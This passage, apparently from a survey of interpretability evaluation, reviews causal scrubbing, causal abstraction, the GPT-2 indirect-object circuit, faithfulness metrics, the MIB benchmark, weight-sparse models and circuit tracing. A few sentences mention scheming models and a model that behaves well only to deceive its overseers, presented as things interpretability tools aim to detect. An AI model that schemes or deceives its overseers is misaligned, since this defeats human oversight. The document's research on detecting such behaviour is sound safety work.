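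The gain from a third token fits the idea that induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage. Of the four heads left intact, one copies the previous token and three often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving them intact raised the score, but only because the hypothesis then made no claim about how their attention varies. The researchers preferred a more specific hypothesis that was nearly as accurate, because attending to copies of a token yields almost the same result as attending to the token itself.

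This study makes a better case for the method than the parenthesis study, because low scores led the researchers to specific mechanisms that the standard account lacked. The 35% was not very surprising, however, since some of the people who had proposed the standard account guessed a figure in roughly the right range when the researchers described the experiment to them. As with autoencoders, the percentage depends on the baseline, and it would have been 96% against a hypothetical baseline loss of 1.00.

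### How false hypotheses pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that its test can accept a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in an important way. Errors can cancel, for instance when a model has a rule of thumb and other parts that weaken the rule's effect where it might not apply. Suppose that on one input the rule adds 2 to the score of the right answer, a second part adds 1 and a third subtracts 1. If the hypothesis includes only the rule, researchers can replace the other two activations with values from an input where both are zero. The total is still 2, so the loss doesn't change, and the hypothesis looks complete although it omits two of the three parts.

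Sampling activations separately can also raise a hypothesis's score for the wrong reason. In the parenthesis study, the researchers made the hypothesis that scored 77% more specific by splitting head 2.1's input at each position into two terms and drawing each from a different string. The score rose to 81%, and to 84% with four terms, even though more swaps should do more damage. Chan and colleagues don't regard the improvement as legitimate, and explain that the mixture diluted stray evidence of imbalance that a single string would have carried.

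The proposed remedy is an adversary who can make the hypothesis more specific or require certain activations to come from the same input, choosing whichever change affects the result most. Here the adversary would require all the terms to come from one string, which restores the experiment that scored 77%. The hypothesis would then be judged by the worst score the adversary found instead of its score on one test, so confidence in the result would depend on how good the search was.

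Averaging also causes cancellation, because higher losses on some inputs can offset lower ones on others. Researchers could compare the whole distribution of losses instead, but Chan and colleagues chose the average because they would otherwise have to explain random variation in the model's output. The essay *interpretability science* objects that a single number is hard to interpret without a reference distribution. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) partly addresses this objection for circuits with statistical tests of explicit claims, including a test of whether a circuit contains parts it doesn't need.

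Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish a detector for one feature from a detector for another if the two always occur together in the dataset. It needs other inputs that match on the relevant feature, and the dataset may contain none. Redwood Research's example is a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. The match must be exact, so if an activation represents a quantity such as a distance, the procedure won't swap it with one from an input where the distance is even slightly different. Redwood Research considers it inconsistent to be this strict about swaps while accepting hypotheses that recover only part of the model's performance.

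Chan and colleagues describe the freedom to redraw the network's graph as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. This freedom lets researchers express almost any hypothesis, but also lets them redraw a whole network as a lookup table. Computation is also a practical obstacle, because the procedure visits a node once for every path from it to the output. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

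### Predicting how the output should change

Causal scrubbing makes only changes that should leave the network's behaviour intact. Researchers can also make a change that should alter the output, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. This approach is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The aim is to find an algorithm people can follow that faithfully simplifies the network.

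The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input but overwrite one activation with its value on a second input, the source. They then do the same with the matching variable in the proposed algorithm and compare the two outputs. In the three-digit network, let the base be 0 0 1 and the source 1 0 0. If A represents the first digit, replacing its activation with the source value should change the network's answer from "no" to "yes", because the algorithm's answer changes when its first digit becomes 1.

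Researchers can grade a partly correct hypothesis in more than one way. One measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these experiments in which the network and the algorithm agree. Another is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis never fails, a measure that a commenter on Redwood Research's post found in one of the Stanford group's earlier papers. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that only the first digit matters, which is false. If researchers overwrite A using every combination of base and source, the outputs disagree only when the source's first digit is 0 and the base's second digit is 1, so the accuracy is 75%. The largest set on which the hypothesis never fails contains half of the inputs, such as those whose second digit is 0.

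The same hypothesis about the same network thus scores 33% under causal scrubbing, 75% on accuracy and 50% on the largest set. The 50% figure is arguably the most useful because it comes with a description of where the explanation can be trusted.

Another commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested also testing changes that should alter the network's behaviour. The reply was that such changes may put the network into a state that never arises on ordinary inputs, where even a correct explanation of its normal operation could fail. That risk is real, but the tests are still valuable because correctly predicting a new answer is harder than identifying changes that leave the behaviour intact.

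Researchers using causal abstraction have to decide which activations might correspond to which variables, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that they may miss a structure that is there if they test the wrong ones. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* used training to search for the right activations in Alpaca, a language model far larger than those in the Redwood studies. Alpaca's task was to decide whether an amount falls between two prices. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve this task perfectly. Because outputs alone could not distinguish them, the researchers scored each by its interchange intervention accuracy on examples held back from the search. The score depends on how well the search worked as well as on the model, and there are proofs that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

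### What to conclude from low scores

Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, later commented on Redwood Research's post that the method was still the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone had explained, "by a pretty large margin". He thought its main contribution was negative results. The induction study had shown that the induction circuit was not as simple as many people claimed. Results were no better than "mediocre" for a published GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Variengien, who had helped to find that circuit, describes applying causal scrubbing to it.

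These results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. He would judge work on internals by its results on practical tasks. Few people adopted the test, and he suspects this is partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Someone replying to his comment notes that the test has had decent success on very small models, including the ones that learned modular arithmetic.

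One of the authors also wrote, some months after publication, that he no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically correct if it scored 95%. The actual scores were so much lower that the explanations might be good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful, and he couldn't tell which from the scores. This is a serious problem for using a score to decide when a network is well understood.

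Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the GPT-4 autoencoder paper, draws the opposite conclusion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares such understanding to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. It would help most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. It would also help researchers judge whether a safety method will keep working on future models that differ from today's.

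Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that the field can measure progress without one. One of his two measures is the previous section's test of whether descriptions of features predict the activations. The other is whether a circuit keeps its full performance under causal scrubbing "or a successor technique". He writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker metrics for now and move to stronger ones as techniques improve.

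Gao doesn't specify which metrics he means. The remark fits the first measure well, since replacing an MLP with Paulo and Belrose's written descriptions did about as well as deleting it. It fits less well with the scores of 72% and 86% under causal scrubbing, unless he means whole models instead of single behaviours in very small ones. His own team recently trained models with mostly zero weights to obtain simpler circuits, and checked each circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, which he acknowledges is a weaker test than full causal scrubbing.

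If every method scores zero on a metric, the metric cannot show which is better. Gao recognises that researchers have little incentive to publish results that look no more impressive than earlier ones under a stricter test. He responds that the field should value rigour more, but Shlegeris's account of why researchers neglected causal scrubbing gives some reason to doubt that it will.

A commenter on Gao's post objects to the goal itself, because a model absorbs more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one narrow question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good informal arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because some parts of a network compensate for others or work against them. This is a strong argument against full understanding by a person, but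 a weaker one against causal scrubbing as an endpoint, because a program can test a hypothesis too large for anyone to read. Redwood Research's interest in the method came largely from uses of that kind, such as automatically comparing the structure of explanations to detect whether a model is behaving well only to deceive its overseers.

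## Faithful circuits for single behaviours

Researchers can also explain one behaviour at a time rather than the whole model. They pick a task with a clear right answer, find the parts of the network that perform it, and ablate everything else to check that those parts still perform it.

Studying a narrow task keeps the hypothesis short enough for a person to read and precise enough for an experiment to refute. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, compare this approach to the use of model organisms in biology, where detailed work on one species produces knowledge that applies to others. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses the term "circuit hypothesis" for the assumption that language models carry out their abilities with small subnetworks. If that assumption is true, researchers could come to understand a model by accumulating circuits.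 A circuit is also easier to test than a causal scrubbing hypothesis, because it only has to specify which parts matter, not what each one represents.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. A simple procedure solves the task. It lists the names so far, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left.

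They measured the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

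The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they changed only what it passed directly to a chosen later part of the model, substituting the head's activation on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They recorded how far the logit difference fell, then repeated the process with the heads that mattered most as the new targets. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

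| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
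| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The evidence for these roles is good for the name movers but weaker for some of the other heads. When the researchers passed a name through the weights of a name mover, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They say they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and they only speculate that the negative name movers stop the model from being overconfident.

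Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident, when removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads began copying the name instead. They suspect this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The circuit also has a large gap. It accounts for 26 attention heads, but the researchers left every MLP in place, and nobody had explained what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

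### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit $C$ on its own, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the averages over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, so that the ablated heads kept information about grammar but not about which name occurred twice. Let $F(C)$ be the circuit's average logit difference, $M$ the whole model, and $K$ a set of heads that the researchers remove from both. They proposed three tests:

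| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small | 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every $K$ in the circuit | Up to 3.09, or 87% |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in the circuit, $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large for some $K$ | At least 1% for every head |

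The faithfulness result is usually given as 87%, the share of the logit difference that the circuit preserves.

Completeness is meant to detect redundant components that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, each able to produce a logit difference of 3 on its own. An explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that subcircuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3, so the incompleteness score is 3.

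A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores were small. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the score most, and found some with scores as high as 3.09. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common. The circuit therefore passes the completeness test or fails it badly depending on how hard someone searches for a counterexample.

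Faithfulness alone establishes little. A simpler circuit without backup or negative name movers had a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but tests with random subsets quickly showed that it was incomplete. A 90% faithfulness threshold would accept this circuit and reject the full one, even though the full one is the better explanation.

### Prompts the circuit was not built on

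Wang and colleagues used the circuit to look for sentences that would make the model answer incorrectly. Since the circuit finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. They repeated it by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause.

| Prompt | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
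| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeating the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeating the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control with the wrong name shows that the damage wasn't caused simply by adding a sentence. Knowing the circuit therefore led to a correct prediction about new prompts, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without it.

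The experiment is much weaker evidence that the circuit itself still applies to such prompts. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happened in the original sentences and which the analysis doesn't cover. The proposed procedure would have discarded both names, so it can't explain why the model still preferred the right one about three-quarters of the time.

### How the score depends on the test

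The 87% also depends on how researchers run the test, even when the sentences are of the original kind. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports the effect of keeping the circuit fixed and changing one choice in the test at a time. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. The alternative is to ablate edges, the connections between parts, so that a head's output changes for some later parts and stays intact for the rest.

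| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects token positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, clearly so for heads but not for edges |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
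| Take the mean over more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of averaging the logit differences first | Much higher |

A score over 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. This overshoot is awkward because it occurs in the version with edges and token positions, which best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Some other combinations would have given scores below 0%, with the circuit favouring the wrong name.

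The last row of the table follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

Scores also varied a lot between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while being too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

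Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because different ablations test different things. The clearest example is a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can be left out under resampling, which leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every input. Three automatic circuit-finding methods seemed to make mistakes on two such models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuits with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

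In the same way, zero ablation would suit a study of how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, and mean ablation a study of how it chooses between two names. But that defence doesn't apply to the order of averaging or the spread between prompts. It also doesn't make published circuits easier to compare, since the seven earlier studies reviewed in the paper used seven different combinations of choices. A threshold for faithfulness needs to specify all these choices, and probably a limit on how much the score may vary from prompt to prompt.

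### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* therefore proposes statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis that the researchers reject if the data would be very unlikely were it true. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit does better than the full model on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%), as it would if the differences between them were due to chance.
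- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its performance more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges would. The researchers estimate the effect of irrelevant edges by adding random paths to the circuit and taking edges out of those.

The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit passes if the data fail to refute it. The researchers tested six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and passed every test. The other four came from trained models and included one that names a year later than a given year and one that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code.

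| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% (fails) | Passes | Passes |
| Indirect object | 24% (fails) | Fails | Fails |
| Later year | 7% (fails) | Fails | Fails |
| Python documentation | 10% (fails) | Fails | Unclear |

The paper's main text counts the last entry, the Python circuit, as minimal, but this contradicts an appendix, which reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges had a significant effect.

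The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that was slightly worse than the model on every input would fail, while one that was far too strong on half of the inputs and far too weak on the rest would pass. Passing also means less when there are few data, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject a hypothesis. The induction circuit passed the independence test on 40 passages, and the researchers did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

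Their easier tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their scores weren't due to chance. But the researchers could delete about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little or no loss of faithfulness. When they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing either circuit alone did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

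The induction circuit did best overall, though it comes from a toy model with two layers of attention heads. In a model of the same shape, the standard account of induction recovered only 35% of the loss under causal scrubbing. The two results are compatible because a circuit can include the right parts even if the description of what they do is too simple.

### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make results comparable by fixing the tasks, the prompts and the ablation. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it mostly compares methods for finding circuits, not individual circuits. Each prompt has a fixed partner with some detail changed, often so that the right answer is different, and the ablated parts take their activations from the partner. The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

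$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the ablated network and 1 if it matches the full one.

As with loss recovered, the score depends on the baseline. The indirect-object circuit's logit difference was 3.10, and the full model's was 3.56. If the fully ablated network had no preference between the names, the circuit would score 87%. If the ablated network preferred the wrong name by 3.56, as it might when all its activations come from a prompt with the opposite answer, the circuit would score 94%.

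A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. The benchmark then plots $f$ against the share of edges $k$ and computes two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and it favours methods that find the parts that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) should be near 0, and it favours methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer. Leaving out the negative name movers could push $f$ above 1, which would improve the CPR but worsen the CMD. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work used "faithfulness" for both aims. CMD is the relevant metric for a claim to understand the model.

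The results published with the benchmark included these distances, where lower is better:

| Task | Model | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| School science questions, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
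| School science questions, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The methods that did best overall use gradients to estimate how much ablating each edge would change the output, which avoids a separate run for every edge. They improve on the manual work of 2022 because they need no human judgement and work on a model about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small.

However, the distances make the methods look better than they are, because small circuits, the ones a person might hope to read, take up little of the range from 0 to 1. A method whose circuits failed completely at every tested size up to 2% of the edges, and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, would still score about 0.03. The type of ablation also affects the score. One method scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small when it searched with activations from the partner prompts and 0.29 when it searched with mean activations, partly because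 the benchmark itself uses the partner prompts.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. They measured how often a method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where guessing would score 50%. The best method on this test scored 81%, and the method with the best overall results scored 71%. Ablating each edge in turn, without approximation, scored only 28%. The researchers suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that ablating edges separately may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many at once.

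A second part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to test what the activations represent. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best arithmetic circuits had a distance of 0.00, rounded to two decimals. But when researchers looked for where the model represents whether to carry a one in addition, the method that did best in this part of the benchmark predicted the model's answer after an intervention only 65% of the time, even at the most favourable layer. Either the search missed the right activations or the model doesn't add by carrying. In both cases, the researchers had located the computation but couldn't say how it works.

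Some ambiguity about the behaviour remains even when the task is fixed. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the benchmark's indirect-object prompts right, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The figures differ partly because Wang and colleagues checked only which of the two names scored higher, whereas the benchmark checks what the model writes.

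### Training models to have small circuits

All these circuits come from models that nobody designed to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They began with dense tables of weights and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

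The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 0.86 on the right answer. A node is a single neuron or channel, a much smaller unit than an attention head. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

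The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP computes two numbers for each token. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. This account covers the whole mechanism down to individual weights, in far more detail than anyone can give for the name movers in GPT-2.

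Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long lists, which dilute the average. The complete model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the altered sentences provided for GPT-2, because the failure was surprising and the circuit explains how it arises.

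Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit by setting each activation to its mean over all the training data, not just over prompts for the task. This is stricter than swapping activations between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so a circuit can omit the parts that copy it and still get a full score. When the means come from all the training data, the circuit has to include those parts. They also ablated only the circuit, and the model's performance on the task collapsed.

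Causal scrubbing would require the circuit to keep working when the omitted nodes take any activation from the training data, which the researchers found much harder to achieve in early experiments. They defend using mean activations instead, arguing that unusual activations should harm performance far more often than help it. They also rescaled each pruned circuit's output scores before measuring the loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

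This method builds a new model instead of explaining an existing one, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers think they will probably never match the most capable systems. A company that wants to understand the model it already sells can't replace it with a sparse one.

Part of their reply is that sparse models could serve as model organisms. If transformers of all kinds learn similar mechanisms, researchers could use a series of sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3, to learn what to look for in other transformers. They found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but this is weak evidence of shared mechanisms, since two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The shared failure on long lists is more persuasive because it is more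 specific. On the other hand, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, and that the same isn't true of dense models. This result is encouraging for work on sparse models, but it also suggests that they differ from dense ones in important ways.

The more direct reply is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Small translators called bridges convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer, and training rewards the pair for matching the dense model's output even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. Gao and colleagues then changed the single number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became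 much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

These results show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that represents the type of quotation mark. They don't show that the dense model uses the same steps to get from that direction to its answer. The dense model also had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. Bridging everything a leading model does would take too much compute, so they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals.

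## The share of behaviours that has been explained

One view is that a model is well understood only when researchers can account for most of its behaviour. A circuit for naming indirect objects or closing quotation marks accounts for very little of what a language model does.

This criterion is close to what people ordinarily mean by understanding a machine, and it removes the temptation to study only easy cases, because every unexplained behaviour lowers the score. To calculate the score, researchers need a method that works on any behaviour without months of manual work, and an agreed way of counting behaviours. They have made more progress on the method than on the counting.

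### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic published its circuit tracing method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

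The procedure starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, which replaces a single MLP, a feature at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and each $W$ is a table of learned weights. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

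Ameisen and colleagues call the model with every MLP replaced by these predictions the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. So replacing every MLP at once need not ruin a model. Paulo and Belrose had feared it would, but they also had to predict their features from written descriptions.

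A model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They correct the transcoder's error at each layer by adding a fixed quantity called an error node, and they keep the original model's attention patterns for that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

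The attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. With attention held fixed, these effects simply add up, so the edges coming into a feature account for its whole input. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in. They influence the answer, and nobody can trace where they came from.

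Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They labelled each feature by looking at passages where it was active, and grouped features with similar roles by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

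They then tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

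The change of the final answer from one capital to the correct new one is the best evidence here, because the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the procedure does almost guarantee the predicted effects between directly connected features, since it holds attention fixed and overwrites the MLP outputs in between.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness test for circuits. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt's tokens to the answer.

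To calculate them, the researchers take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale so that the edges coming into each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges. If $A$ is the table of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is given by

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every path followed backwards from the answer ends either at a token or at an error node, and the replacement score is the tokens' share.

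Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. Completeness is then 0.80 regardless of path length, but a path of two edges keeps only 64% of its influence, and a path of four keeps 41%. Ameisen and colleagues give two graphs of how the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The loss along longer paths probably explains most of the difference between the two graphs.

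| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length on another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| A separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40. Both results are close to the actual replacement scores. The cross-layer transcoder leaves slightly less error at each step, but it gains far more from having fewer steps.

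However, the steps that the cross-layer version collapses may be real. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer version produces a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapses into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" gradually, the cross-layer graph does not show this. A version with a higher score can therefore describe the mechanism less accurately.

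Both scores describe the local replacement model, which can reach the same answer as the original model through different computations. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing that feature from the original model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more in later layers.

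*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62 for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its transcoder allows 360 active features per token and can assign them to the layers where they help most, with up to 14 in a middle layer and fewer than one, on average, in the last. The prompts and the model differ from Anthropic's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the method works on larger open models. The transcoder still leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

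A perfect score is also easy to get. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing has replaced the neurons and so there are no errors. Such a graph could still be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, researchers could do without error nodes, and coverage would depend entirely on whether anyone can say what the neurons do.

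### How much of a graph a person can read

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune these graphs by keeping the nodes that most influence the answer, and count everything they remove as error. The results below are for one prompt that ends in an acronym.

| Share of influence the pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
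| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the two papers are smaller still, with perhaps a dozen groups of features, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score them. The diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that activate when a prompt is about maths. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version of both scores, which counts only features in a labelled group as explained. This seems better for a claim about understanding, since a feature that nobody has interpreted is not much more useful than an error node.

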